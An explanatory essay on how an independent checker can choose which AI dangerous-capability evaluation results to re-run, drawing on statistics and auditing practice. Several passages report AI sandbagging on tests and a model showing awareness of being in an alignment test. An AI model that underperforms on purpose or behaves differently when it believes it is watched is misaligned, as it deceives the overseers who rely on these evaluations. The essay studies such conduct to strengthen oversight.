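C is 10 points below its threshold and the longer version of A is only 3 points below, yet C is about 40 times as likely to have a true score above its threshold. Distance from the threshold has to be measured in standard errors, because sorting by percentage points would put these two results in the wrong order.

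The bell curve is slightly inaccurate for tests this short. An exact calculation that treats every true score as equally likely beforehand gives 14% instead of 13% for C and 0.2% instead of 0.1% for B, differences too small to change anyone's plans.

The assumption of no prior information matters more. Suppose other tests had led the checker to expect a true score of about 50% on A's test, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Combining that expectation with the reported 57% would lower the chance from 27% to about 3%. If the checker had expected 62%, the chance would instead be about 44%. The simple calculation is still reasonable for a first ranking because it doesn't depend on anyone's expectations.

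The standard error also depends on whether the questions are independent. If A's 100 questions came in 20 groups of five, and the model tended to get all five questions in a group right or all five wrong, the test would provide little more information than 20 independent questions. The standard error would then be about 11 points, and the chance of reaching the threshold would be about 39%.

Repeated attempts cause a similar difficulty. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports scores on 42 hard software problems. The threshold was a pass rate above 50%, averaged over 10 runs, and Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 problems, or 39.5%. If the 10 runs count as 420 separate attempts, the gap is more than four standard errors and the chance of a true score over 50% is practically nil. But every run used the same 42 problems, so averaging the runs reduces the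 randomness in the model's answers but not in the choice of problems. With a sample size of 42, the gap is 1.4 standard errors and the chance is about 8%. The 8% figure seems the right one here, because Anthropic used the problems to judge whether a model could do most software tasks of a certain length, not just these 42.

### Errors that more questions don't fix

A score also depends on elicitation, the developer's effort to draw out the model's ability. For Opus 4, Anthropic gave the model tools and a harness, rewrote prompts after studying its failures, and let it reason at length in most tests. Where it could, the company used a version without safeguards, so that refusals wouldn't count as failures. Skipping any of these steps would usually lower the score. It is much harder to make a model display an ability it doesn't have, so errors in elicitation mostly make scores too low.

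There are exceptions. Anthropic found that its models could score very highly on some computational biology tasks by looking up or remembering published answers, which made them seem more capable than they were. On one long virology task, the released models did better than the versions without safeguards.

If weak elicitation hid 5 points of ability in each of the invented results, the chance that the true score reaches the threshold would rise from 27% to 66% for A, from 13% to 29% for C, and from 0.1% to 1% for B. On the 2,000-question version of A, it would rise from 0.3% to 96%. A longer test makes the score more precise, but the score will still be too low if the developer didn't get the best out of the model. Five points may be an underestimate, given how much a larger token budget helped in the British hacking test.

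The choice of scoring rule can matter more than either. On a set of questions about creative biology, Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but it scored 0.81 when Anthropic counted only the best of 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker would not know which of the 30 answers was right. This is sensible, but it depends on what an attacker can check. Standard errors don't account for the choice of scoring rule.

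If the developer's elicitation was weak, a re-run by the same method will be weak too. For a result near its threshold, the checker should therefore ask what the developer tried and when it stopped. If money remains after the exact re-run, a run with a larger budget or better prompts is probably worth more than a second exact re-run. The checker should report this additional run separately, since a higher score wouldn't show that the developer's own run was faulty.

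### Pollution readings just under the limit

There is good evidence, though from outside AI, that measurements drift to the convenient side of a limit. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants hire and pay private auditors, who measure their emissions and report to the regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers randomly assigned the auditors and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

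The engineers measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods, typically about 10 days later, so their visits were much like re-runs. Towards the end of the experiment, they also visited plants that were still under the old system. For airborne particles, auditors had reported that 73% of those plants were at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit and 7% were over it. The engineers found 19% in that range and 59% over the limit.

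The engineers' readings did not show the same bunching. They would have if it had an innocent explanation, such as plants cleaning up just enough to comply or the regulator setting the limit at a level that suited the plants.

Some of the false readings were harmless. The engineers found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a narrow pass was cheaper than measuring and documenting a very low reading. Auditors typically charged about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors presumably measured nothing. A checker who re-runs AI results near a threshold should likewise expect some errors that don't affect any decision.

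The 59% figure may not hold for all plants under the old system. The paper's introduction calls the engineers' sample of those plants random, but according to a footnote, the researchers gave priority to plants whose auditors also worked under the new system. This selection doesn't explain the gap between 7% and 59%, because both figures describe the same group of plants.

Auditors working under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a violation as compliance, and the plants cut their pollution. The auditors still reported 39% of plants in the band just below the particle limit, while the engineers found 14% there. The researchers made all the changes together, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the random repeat readings and how much from the way auditors were hired and paid.

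### Exam papers just under the pass mark

A rule requiring second checks near the threshold seems to have made matters worse in New York's Regents exams, which students must pass to finish high school. Teachers used to mark the papers of students at their own school. Until 2011, different teachers had to re-mark the open questions on any maths or science paper that scored 60 to 64, just short of the usual pass mark of 65.

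In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues studied about 1.63 million New York City exams from 2004 to 2010. They fitted a smooth curve to the scores, leaving out those close to the pass marks of 55 and 65, to estimate how many exams should have scored near each pass mark. Then they counted how many exams were missing just below each pass mark and how many extra there were at or just above it. They concluded that teachers had inflated about 44% of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just short, or around 6% of all the exams.

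In 2011, after newspapers had reported the pattern, the state banned the second marking. The share of near-miss papers inflated at the 65 mark fell from between 62% and 73% in June 2010, depending on the group of schools, to between 13% and 17% a year later. In 2012 some schools sent their papers to central locations, where teachers from other schools marked them. Inflation at those schools fell to 0.4%, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and stayed at about 12% elsewhere. Press attention could explain part of the fall in 2011, but it can't easily explain why only the schools with central marking improved the following year.

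Money doesn't seem to have been the motive. Schools in an experiment that tied bonuses partly to Regents results inflated 41% of near-miss papers, slightly less than the 44% at comparison schools. Dee and colleagues think that teachers mostly wanted to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing. An AI evaluator who likes the team and knows how a high score would hurt it could be lenient for the same reason, even with no financial stake, which people sometimes equate with independence.

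A checker can't use either study to estimate how many AI results are wrong. The researchers in New York could see the pattern because they had over a million marks on a common scale, but they still couldn't identify the individual papers behind it. Forty results from different tests are far too few for that method. A score just below a threshold is a reason to check a result, but it doesn't show that the result is wrong.

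### Stopping when the score looks right

Scores can also cluster just below a threshold without false readings or lenient marking. Suppose a model's true score is 62% and the threshold is 60%. On a test of 100 questions, it would score below 60% about a third of the time. If the team kept adjusting the set-up and retesting with fresh questions until a score fell below 60%, it would get one within five tries nearly nine times in ten. Each adjustment might be defensible, and this could happen even if none of them improved the test.

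In *The Random Analyst*, Biau (2026) examines a related problem mathematically, in which an analyst tries many methods and reports the most favourable result. In one example, each of 2,981 methods gives an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 0.1. The largest estimate is on average about 0.35 too high, or three and a half standard errors. If a second analyst collects new data and repeats the whole search, both answers will be too high, and they will usually be close together because the largest of so many estimates varies much less than any single one.

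Developers don't try thousands of set-ups for one test, so the effect on a real score would be much smaller. But the example shows that two runs can agree because they share the same bias. This happens if the checker allows the set-up to be tuned again and then takes the most convenient score. Biau shows that fresh data remove the bias if the chosen method stays fixed. For an AI test, this means settling the developer's final set-up before the re-run, then making new attempts, with new questions of the same kind if any exist.

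### The Claude Opus 4 uplift trial

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 include a result close to its threshold. It comes from an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do at a task with a model's help. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and others also had a Claude model without safeguards. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

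Anthropic had set two limits. An uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and an uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. People without the model scored 25% on average, and people with Opus 4 scored 63%, an uplift of 2.53. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, gave an uplift of 1.70.

Opus 4 was within the acceptable band, but not by much. Anthropic reported the averages as 25% ± 13% and 63% ± 13% without defining the ± figures, and the margin of error on the uplift depends on what they mean. Uplift is the ratio of the two averages, so the errors in both contribute to its error. The estimates here use the logarithm of the uplift and assume nine people in each group. If the ± figures are standard deviations, which describe the spread among participants, there is about a 29% chance that the true uplift was above 2.8 and almost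 no chance that it reached 5. If they are standard errors of the averages, the chances are about 43% and 11%. These estimates are rough because the groups are so small, but on either reading the trial couldn't show that the true uplift was safely below 2.8.

Anthropic reached much the same view. It called the result "sufficiently close" that it couldn't rule out the need for its ASL-3 safeguards, which were stricter than those on any model it had released before. Anthropic's rules required the stricter safeguards unless it had determined that a model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold, so a result just below the threshold was enough to trigger them. Opus 4's scores on two long virology tasks, 83% and 72%, also supported this view. Anthropic treated scores under 50% on these tasks as reassuring and scores over 80% as a sign that the model had crossed the threshold. It released the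 model with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without having determined that the model needed them.

Once Anthropic had made that decision, there was little reason to re-run the Opus 4 trial, just as there is little reason to re-check CB-1 for Opus 5.5. A checker had more reason to check the Sonnet 4 result, although it was further from the limit, because Anthropic released that model with the weaker safeguards. By the same rough method, the chance that its true uplift was above 2.8 is 0.5% if the ± figures are standard deviations and about 20% if they are standard errors, and a checker could find out which they are with one email.

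Sonnet 4's scores were also likely too low, because Anthropic had tested an earlier and probably less capable version than the one it released. It planned further tests but didn't expect them to change its decision. On the virology tasks, Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 64%, in the middle range where Anthropic's criteria called for more evaluation. This doesn't show that the decision was wrong, and every participant in the trial made critical mistakes, with or without Claude. But a checker who looked only for the score closest to a limit would have picked the wrong model to check first.

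### Crossing the threshold by luck

A re-run of a result near a threshold will often land on the other side even if nobody made a mistake. If the true score for A is exactly 57%, a perfect re-run on 100 new questions has about a 27% chance of reaching 60%. With five results like A, the chance that at least one re-run reaches 60% is about 79%. A checker who reported each crossing as an error would soon, and rightly, lose the developer's trust.

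The checker should compare the two scores with each other as well as with the threshold. The difference between two honest runs of A has a standard error of about 7 points, so a re-run would have to score roughly 71% for the difference to reach two standard errors. The required score would be lower if the checker reused the same questions, because the choice of questions would then affect both runs in the same way. Either way, a re-run of this size can catch a broken harness or the wrong version of the model, but it is unlikely to catch a 3-point error, which would be enough to put A on the wrong side of the threshold.

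This is a serious limit on the approach, and the main remedy is a longer test. With about 740 questions and the same 57% score, the chance that A's true score reaches the threshold would fall to 5%. If that many questions don't exist, the checker can report that the test is too short to support the claim. The developer can then write more questions or apply the stronger safeguards anyway, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.

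### Checking only one side

Re-running only the scores below a threshold can introduce a bias. Dee and colleagues rejected the explanation that New York's teachers were simply correcting honest errors in the papers they marked twice, because the surplus papers in maths and science sat almost exactly on the pass marks. Honest corrections would have left the scores more spread out. Even on the most charitable reading, they wrote, teachers corrected only errors that had hurt students, and only enough to reach the pass mark.

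An AI checker could make the same mistake in the opposite direction. Suppose again that A's true score is 57%. One run has a 27% chance of wrongly putting A over the threshold. If the checker re-runs every score below 60% and treats the threshold as crossed when either run reaches it, that chance rises to 47%. If the checker instead averages the two runs, each with its own questions, the chance falls to about 20%.

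A stated margin is a better form of caution than accepting the 47%. Some people would accept it because wrongly strengthening safeguards usually does less harm than wrongly leaving them weak. But the rule then works as an unannounced lower threshold, and how much lower depends on the length of the test. Anthropic used a stated margin when it set its limit at 2.8, well below the 5 that it considered dangerous.

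The checker should also re-run a few evaluations with reported scores just above the threshold. Errors there rarely put anyone in danger, but the checker needs the comparison to tell why re-runs below the threshold came out higher. If re-runs come out higher on both sides, the cause is probably general, such as a better harness. If they come out higher only for scores reported just below the threshold, the threshold itself probably influenced the developer's original scores.

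### Thresholds without a number

A checker can't calculate the gap without a numerical threshold, and sometimes there isn't one. For example, when Deloitte's biosecurity specialists spent three days probing the Claude 4 models, Anthropic asked them for a written judgment of whether releasing the models without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk. Anthropic also keeps some of its biological thresholds and results secret, though it shares its complete assessment with the outside partners who test its models before release. A checker without that access can't calculate the gap for those results either.

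Even a numerical threshold may be less exact than it looks. On 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 did better than experts on 17, against a threshold of 27. The gap is about three and a half standard errors, which would put the chance that the model truly crosses the threshold at about 0.02%. But people graded the answers by hand, and Anthropic considered the scoring unreliable for that reason. The 0.02% is therefore not credible, although a shortfall of 10 questions out of 33 is still fairly reassuring. Regrading the same answers would take less work than a full re-run and would test the scoring that Anthropic doubted.

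Developers sometimes use an earlier model's score as the threshold instead of a fixed number. The creative biology test had no clear pass mark, so Anthropic treated a score similar to Claude Sonnet 3.7's as weak evidence of safety. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 and Sonnet 3.7 had averaged 0.41, which Anthropic considered comparable. Anthropic also warned that gradual changes can hide the crossing of a threshold, so it declined to rely on this test. Three successive gains of 0.04 would each look like no change, but together they would raise the score by 0.12.

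The developer concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2 partly by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. When a developer relies on such a comparison, the checker should measure the gap from the last model the developer cleared on that model's own test results, rather than from the previous release.

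## Scores that look out of line

A score far from any threshold can still be wrong. Sometimes the only clue is that it doesn't fit the other evidence about the model, as when a new model beats its predecessor on every coding test but does worse at hacking. An *anomalous score* is a reported result that differs from what other evidence predicts by more than a tolerance set in advance. The Frontier Model Forum similarly advises re-running "surprising" results, but surprise depends on what the checker happened to expect. Financial auditors deal with this by writing down their expectation beforehand.

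### The auditor's method

Auditors call this an analytical procedure. The PCAOB's *Substantive Analytical Procedures* (AS 2305) sets out the method, and *ISA 520* is the international equivalent.

Suppose a company reports $6 million in wages. The auditor estimates what the wages should be without using the reported figure. If the company has 100 staff earning about $50,000 each, the estimate is $5 million. The auditor then decides how large a difference to accept without investigation, say $300,000, and only then compares the two figures. The $1 million gap is over that limit, so the auditor looks for the reason, which could be overtime, payments to people who don't work there, or a poor estimate.

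ACCA, a professional body for accountants, warns in *Analytical procedures* against computing the difference first and letting it influence the expectation or the tolerance. An auditor who has already seen the $6 million can easily think of some overtime to justify an expectation of $5.8 million.

In 2024 the PCAOB proposed an explicit ban on "circular auditing", in which an auditor uses a company's own figure to work out what that figure should be. A checker would make the same mistake by predicting a score from an index that already includes it. An experiment in *DualEval* (2026) suggests how much this matters. The researchers took real test results, relabelled some of weak models' failures on hard questions as successes, and then searched for successes that a model's ability didn't predict. The search worked best when they estimated abilities and difficulties from the original data. When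 they used the altered data, it worked less well but still better than guessing, presumably because the false successes had raised the expectations.

The tolerance is more contentious. The PCAOB's proposal capped it at the tolerable misstatement, and the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, used its *Comment Letter* (2024) to ask the board to remove the cap. The cap seems right in principle for AI results, because a wider tolerance would let through errors large enough to change a decision. But a narrow tolerance doesn't help if the expectation is vague. The PCAOB reported that its staff had seen auditors use expectations too imprecise to reveal a difference, and expectations for AI scores are often less precise than those for wages.

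Comparing results with expectations takes little work, so a checker can do it for all 40 before re-running any. According to an SEC *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024), auditors sometimes do something similar, using software to analyse every transaction in an account and pick out items to investigate.

### Predicting an AI score

The obvious starting point is the predecessor's score on the same test. A new model should usually do better, and an index of general capability can help estimate by how much. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. They place models and tests on one scale and predict each score as

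expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*x*), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope describes how quickly scores rise as models improve.

Suppose the predecessor scored 70%, or σ(0.85), and the test has a slope of 2. If the new model is 0.15 units more capable, about the increase from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5 on this scale, its expected score is σ(0.85 + 2 × 0.15), or 76%. The checker has to estimate the 0.15 from other tests, or the calculation becomes circular.

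An index gives only a rough prediction. Ho and colleagues' method explained an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 20 points, explaining 81% of the variation leaves a typical error of about 9 points. Some prediction errors reflect real differences between models. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Ho and colleagues see this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code.

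A model's scores on related benchmarks can give a closer prediction. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. They found that two numbers per model account for most of the variation, one for its general capability and one for its leaning towards some kinds of task over others. Their tool, BenchPress, uses this pattern to predict missing scores. When they hid half of each model's scores, its predictions had a median error of 4.6 points.

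People predict scores much less accurately when they have only a description of the test. In a small study in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), seven doctoral students in language processing and machine learning made 140 such predictions and did little better than someone who guessed the average score every time.

| Basis for the prediction | Error |
|---|---|
| BenchPress, all predictions | 4.6 points (median) |
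| BenchPress, the 20% of predictions it rated most reliable | 1.8 points (median) |
| GPT-5.5, shown similar models' scores without names | 4.7 points (median) |
| GPT-5.5, shown the same scores with names | 3.5 points (median) |
| Doctoral students, from a description | 19.6 points (mean) |
| The average score, every time | 21.7 points (mean) |

GPT-5.5's better result with names is less useful than it looks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that the model may have memorized published leaderboards, in which case its "prediction" could be the figure the checker wants to test.

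They also report a median error of 2.57 points when BenchPress is given ten of a new model's scores, but the 4.6-point figure is a better guide because the lower one counts the ten known scores as predictions with zero error. For a model with 30 scores, the median of all 30 errors would be the 25th percentile of the errors on the 20 hidden scores.

Predictions for dangerous-capability tests will probably be worse. BenchPress did best on benchmarks with results from many models, especially if scores on another benchmark correlated closely with them. A private test of virology skills may have neither advantage. But removing every other benchmark on the same topic as the one being predicted made no detectable difference to BenchPress's accuracy, so a checker may be able to roughly predict a hacking score from mathematics and general coding scores, even without other hacking tests.

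The best basis for an expected score is someone else's run of the same test on the same model, but such runs are scarce. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on openly downloadable models and found that only eight included any third-party evaluation. Another 22 copied at least some of their comparison scores from other reports, so the score a developer lists for a model's predecessor may come from a different set-up. The checker should trace that score to its source before using it to set an expectation.

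All these methods can miss a fault that affects every test. If the developer ran all 40 evaluations on the wrong version of the model, a prediction based on the model's other scores would be wrong in the same direction, and no score would stand out. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider whether their data come from independent sources, but most of the scores in BenchPress come from developers' own publications. Outside runs are therefore valuable even if they cover only two or three tests.

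### Result D

Result D in the invented list is a score of 61% on 200 questions, where the checker expected 76% with a prediction error of 4 points. The reported score has a standard error of 3.45 points. The checker combines the two sources of error:

√(3.45² + 4²) = 5.28 points

D's score is 15 points below the expected 76%, or about 2.8 combined standard errors. A strict auditor would calculate the standard error from the expected score, which is known before the result, and would find a gap of about 3.0 combined standard errors. If the checker has set the tolerance at two combined standard errors, D is anomalous by either calculation.

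This conclusion depends heavily on the standard error of 4 points. If errors follow a normal distribution, that corresponds to a median error of 2.7 points, which BenchPress achieved only for the roughly half of its predictions that it rated most reliable. Its overall median error of 4.6 points corresponds to a standard error of about 6.8, which would put D only about 2.0 combined standard errors low, right at the cut. D's position is even less clear because a few of BenchPress's errors are very large, so a miss of 15 points is more common than a normal distribution would suggest. The checker should therefore test the prediction method on older models' scores and use the error found there.

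Even with the right standard error, sound results will sometimes look wrong. A sound result has about a 4.6% chance of falling more than two standard errors from its expected value in either direction. If all 40 results are sound, the checker should expect about two false alarms and has an 84% chance of at least one. A cutoff of three standard errors would reduce the expected number to about 0.1, but would miss D.

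D's score of 2.8 standard errors below expectation is weak evidence of a problem, because the chance that at least one of 40 sound results would be that far out is about one in six. The low score is enough reason to re-run D, but publishing an accusation based on it would be unfair.

False alarms increase quickly if the checker overestimates how precise the predictions are. If all 40 tests were like D and the true prediction error were 6.8 points instead of 4, the same cut would flag about seven sound results, and the checker might use the whole re-run budget on them. A wider tolerance in the direction where an error would do little harm can partly reduce this problem, but the checker has to choose it before looking at the scores.

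### What an odd score may mean

Different faults can produce the same odd score. OpenAI lists five hazards that evaluators should look for: shortcuts that earn undeserved credit, refusals, contamination, broken problems and sandbagging. Shortcuts and contamination usually make a score too high, while refusals, broken problems and sandbagging usually make it too low. The arithmetic of a score and the variation between repeated scores can also reveal a mistake.

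| What the checker sees | Possible causes | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| A score that is too high | Answers in the training data; shortcuts in the task or the scoring | Transcripts of successes |
| A score that is too low | A small budget or poor prompts; refusals; broken tools; deliberate underperformance | Transcripts of failures |
| A score that no number of correct answers could produce | A typing error; missing questions; an unreported change in scoring | The count of correct answers |
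| Repeated scores that are too similar | Copied results; one run reported as several; a setting that makes the model repeat its answers | The log of each run |

Unusual scores can also have innocent causes, and the most common is probably a difference in test software or prompts. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite earlier work in which changing the test harness moved scores by more than 5 points. A model may also do well on one kind of test because it was trained for that kind of task. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes models trained to rate other models' answers. These models scored above their own average on tests of which answer people prefer, and below it on mathematics. The differences were modest but consistent, and the models' purpose is enough to explain them.

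Breaking a score down by topic can narrow the possible explanations. The PCAOB notes that monthly figures are usually more informative than annual ones, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out over a year. Suppose D's 200 questions are split evenly across four topics, and the checker expected 38 correct answers out of 50 on each. If the model got 38 right on three topics and 8 on the fourth, its total would be 122, which is the reported 61%. A broken tool or a block of refusals would then be more likely than a generally weak set-up, which should lower all four scores.

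A wrong answer in the answer key usually won't make a new model's score look out of line. It lowers the predecessor's score too, so the expected score already reflects the error. A tool failure that affected only the new model's run is much easier to notice.

#### Impossible scores

Some reported scores are mathematically impossible. On 200 questions, with one attempt at each and no partial credit, every possible score is a multiple of 0.5%, so a model could score 61.0% or 61.5% but not 61.3%. Researchers use the same idea, called the GRIM test, to find impossible averages in published papers. A checker needs only the score, the number of questions and the scoring rule, so they can test the whole list in an afternoon.

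The check is useless on tests with more than 1,000 questions, where almost any percentage with one decimal place is possible. The checker also has to count repeated attempts. Claude Opus 4's average of 16.6 problems out of 42 would be impossible in a single run, but Anthropic averaged 10 runs, and 166 successes in 420 attempts gives exactly that figure. An impossible score usually has a mundane cause, such as someone leaving three crashed questions out of the total. The checker should ask for the raw count before planning a re-run, since the count alone may explain the score.

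#### Scores that are too similar

Repeated results should vary somewhat by chance. Suppose a developer reports scores of 57, 57, 57, 58 and 57% on five separate sets of 100 questions. The standard error of each score is about 5 points, so five genuine results would agree this closely less than once in a thousand tries. Perhaps someone copied a result, or ran one set and reported it five times.

If all five runs used the same 100 questions, close agreement means much less. A model may answer most questions the same way every time, particularly if the developer has turned down the randomness in its answers. The checker therefore needs to know which parts of the test changed between runs.

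### Low scores on dangerous abilities

Developers advertise high scores in coding and mathematics, so people are used to distrusting scores that look too good. On a test of dangerous abilities, developers have an incentive to get low scores, so an unexpectedly low score deserves at least as much suspicion as an unexpectedly high score in mathematics. If D measures hacking skill, a checker who looks only for inflated results will not flag it.

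Weak elicitation can also lower a score by accident. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness used compaction, which preserves the important parts of a long session as it goes on. A developer who left compaction out could get a low score.

The model may also underperform on purpose. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a model that was hiding its ability. Auditors suspected it because it did oddly poorly on an easy science test, but they judged the evidence "suspicious but not conclusive".

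A developer may have a good reason for a low score. For example, it may have removed virology papers from the training data, so the model knows less than its general ability suggests. In that case, the developer should have a record of the decision from before the test. Training the model to refuse is different because it lowers the score without removing the knowledge. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report how many samples refusals affected, and a checker can ask for that number first.

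### When outsiders get a different answer

Scores can rarely be compared between parties, because usually only one party has reported a result. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) assembled about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models, and 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Among the remaining pairs, 7.2% had scores that differed by more than 5% between parties. In a narrower set of 181 cases where several organisations reported the same measure, just over half (94) differed by more than 5%.

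This doesn't mean that half of all reported scores are wrong, because the cases are few, nobody chose them at random, and some compare two outside organisations instead of a developer and an outsider. The 5% threshold also ignores the length of the test. Two honestly reported scores of around 76% on 100 questions would differ by more than 5 points about 40% of the time if each run used its own questions. Such gaps would be less common if the runs shared questions, as runs of a public benchmark usually do. Different set-ups seem a likely cause of many of the gaps, but the records have too little detail to confirm it. For 180 pairs of a developer's score and an outsider's, the developers had filled in none of the basic fields needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on answer length, and the outsiders had filled in about 17%.

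A rule based on expected scores would probably have missed the shortcuts that raised METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 from about 6 hours to about 13. Ho and colleagues provide a formula that links their capability scale to METR's time horizons (the length of task a model can handle):

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

By this formula, 13 hours and 6 hours differ by about 0.21 units of capability. That is less than five months of progress at the measured rate, and about the gap between the first- and tenth-ranked models. The formula comes from earlier models and may not hold at this level, but either figure would have looked plausible for a leading model.

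In another case, the score looked normal but the model's written reasoning made it less reassuring. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might cause its developers to block its release or remove some of its abilities. The model still scored 100% on both versions of one test, so its behaviour showed little sign of sandbagging. But when Apollo examined its written reasoning, 52% of the samples showed moderate or stronger signs that the model knew it was in an alignment test, compared with none of the control samples. A model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere. No rule about unusual scores would have caught this, because an honest model should also score 100%.

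### Investigating before re-running

Auditors investigate large differences from what they expected. The PCAOB suggests reconsidering the expectation and asking the company's management about the difference, but says that auditors should ordinarily corroborate management's answers with other evidence. If the difference remains unexplained, the auditor has to do more tests and should consider that the risk of a material error may be higher.

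For D, the checker would first make sure that the expected 76% refers to the same questions and scoring rule, then ask the developer for the scores by topic, the number of refusals and a sample of failed attempts. Suppose the developer replies that a software tool was unavailable for one topic. If the log shows the tool's errors, the checker knows what went wrong and can ask the developer to repeat those 50 questions with the tool working. If the developer has no explanation, or one that the log contradicts, D should move up the list for a full re-run.

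A score that matches its expectation can still be wrong. With a tolerance of about 10 points, the method can't detect the 3-point error that would put result A on the wrong side of its threshold. The PCAOB also warns that analytical procedures alone are poorly suited to detecting fraud and are unlikely to provide enough evidence where the risk of material error is significant. A developer inventing a score would presumably choose a believable one, and can find one using the same public data as the checker.

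## Keeping a random share

A developer that knows how a checker picks targets can usually work out which results nobody will repeat. Suppose a model would truly score 62% on a 100-question hacking test with a threshold of 60%, and the developer reports 45%. The reported score is three standard errors below the threshold, and if the previous model scored 43%, the new score doesn't look unusual either. The checker would not re-run the test unless it had allowed for an error of 15 points when deciding which results were material.

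The remedy is to choose some re-runs by chance. The checker first sets aside the *certain group*, the results it will definitely re-run, and then draws the *random share* from the rest. Every result outside the certain group has a *selection probability*, the chance, fixed before the draw, that the checker will re-run it. In the invented case, the checker can do ten re-runs. Four results are in the certain group and the checker draws six from the other 36, so each of those has a selection probability of one in six, or about 17%.

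### What chance adds to targeting

The false 45% now carries a 17% risk of being re-run, compared with almost none under pure targeting. If a developer misreports one such result for each of four models, the chance that the checker will re-run at least one of them rises to about 52%. For a developer that weighs only expected gains and losses, a one-in-six chance of detection deters misreporting if the penalty is more than five times the gain. The engineers in the Gujarat pollution experiment repeated a similar share of readings (20%), which was one of several changes that together made the auditors more honest.

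Most errors are presumably accidental, and an accidental error may not make a result look suspicious. Someone may copy a score from the wrong row of a spreadsheet, or run a few evaluations on an older version of the model, and get a believable number. A checker who looks only at suspicious results will miss such errors. Random draws are especially likely to catch a fault that affects many results. If a faulty harness had spoiled ten of the 36 results, six random draws would include at least one of the ten about 88% of the time.

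Random re-runs are also the only ones that support an estimate of the overall error rate. One discrepancy among the six random re-runs would suggest about six among the 36, with a very wide margin of error. Two wrong results among the four in the certain group wouldn't imply that half of all the results were wrong, because the checker picked those four for being important or doubtful.

### Unpredictability in the auditing rules

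Financial auditors have a similar problem, because a company's staff can see what the auditors looked at last year. PCAOB's *AS 2301* (2010) therefore requires auditors to "incorporate an element of unpredictability" when they select procedures from year to year. The earlier version, PCAOB's *The Auditor's Responses to the Risks of Material Misstatement* (2010), or Auditing Standard 13, has the same wording.

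The PCAOB gives five examples. Auditors can test accounts they would otherwise skip because of the amount or the assessed risk. They can pick items that are smaller than usual or outside their customary criteria. They can also change the timing of their work, turn up unannounced, or visit different branches each year.

The revised international auditing standard on fraud, ISA 240, requires unpredictability in audits because people inside a company who know the auditors' normal procedures may be better placed to hide fraud. The standard covers financial periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026, and its text appears in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025).

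Its examples overlap with the PCAOB's, but it adds a few, such as changing the sampling method or lowering the threshold at which auditors investigate an unusual figure. An AI checker could similarly investigate differences above 1.5 standard errors instead of two, without telling the developer.

Neither standard requires a random draw. Auditors can comply by using their own judgment to pick something unexpected, and the revised ISA 240 also lets them decide how unpredictable to be. This may be enough to worry a dishonest company. But if nobody knows how likely each item was to be picked, the auditor can't use the findings to estimate how many errors remain, and choices that surprise the company at first may become predictable.

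### How much six random re-runs can find

Suppose *k* of the *N* results outside the certain group are wrong, and the checker draws *n* of them without drawing any result twice. The chance of drawing at least one wrong result is

1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) ÷ C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the chance that every drawn result is sound. If three of the 36 are wrong, the first draw has a 33 in 36 chance of being sound, the second 32 in 35, and so on:

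33/36 × 32/35 × 31/34 × 30/33 × 29/32 × 28/31 = 0.57

The checker therefore has about a 43% chance of drawing at least one of the three wrong results. The table shows how this chance changes with the number of wrong results and the number of draws.

| Wrong results among the 36 | 6 draws | 12 draws | 23 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 33% | 64% |
| 3 | 43% | 72% | 96% |
| 5 | 62% | 89% | Over 99% |
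| 10 | 88% | 99% | Over 99% |
| Most that could still be wrong if every re-run holds up (95% confidence) | 13 | 6 | 2 |

The last row matters when a checker reports a clean set of re-runs. If 13 of the 36 results were wrong, a random draw of six would still contain only sound results about 5.2% of the time, and if 14 were wrong, about 3.8% of the time. By the usual 95% standard, six clean re-runs therefore rule out 14 or more wrong results but not 13, which is over a third of the list. This doesn't mean that 13 are likely to be wrong.

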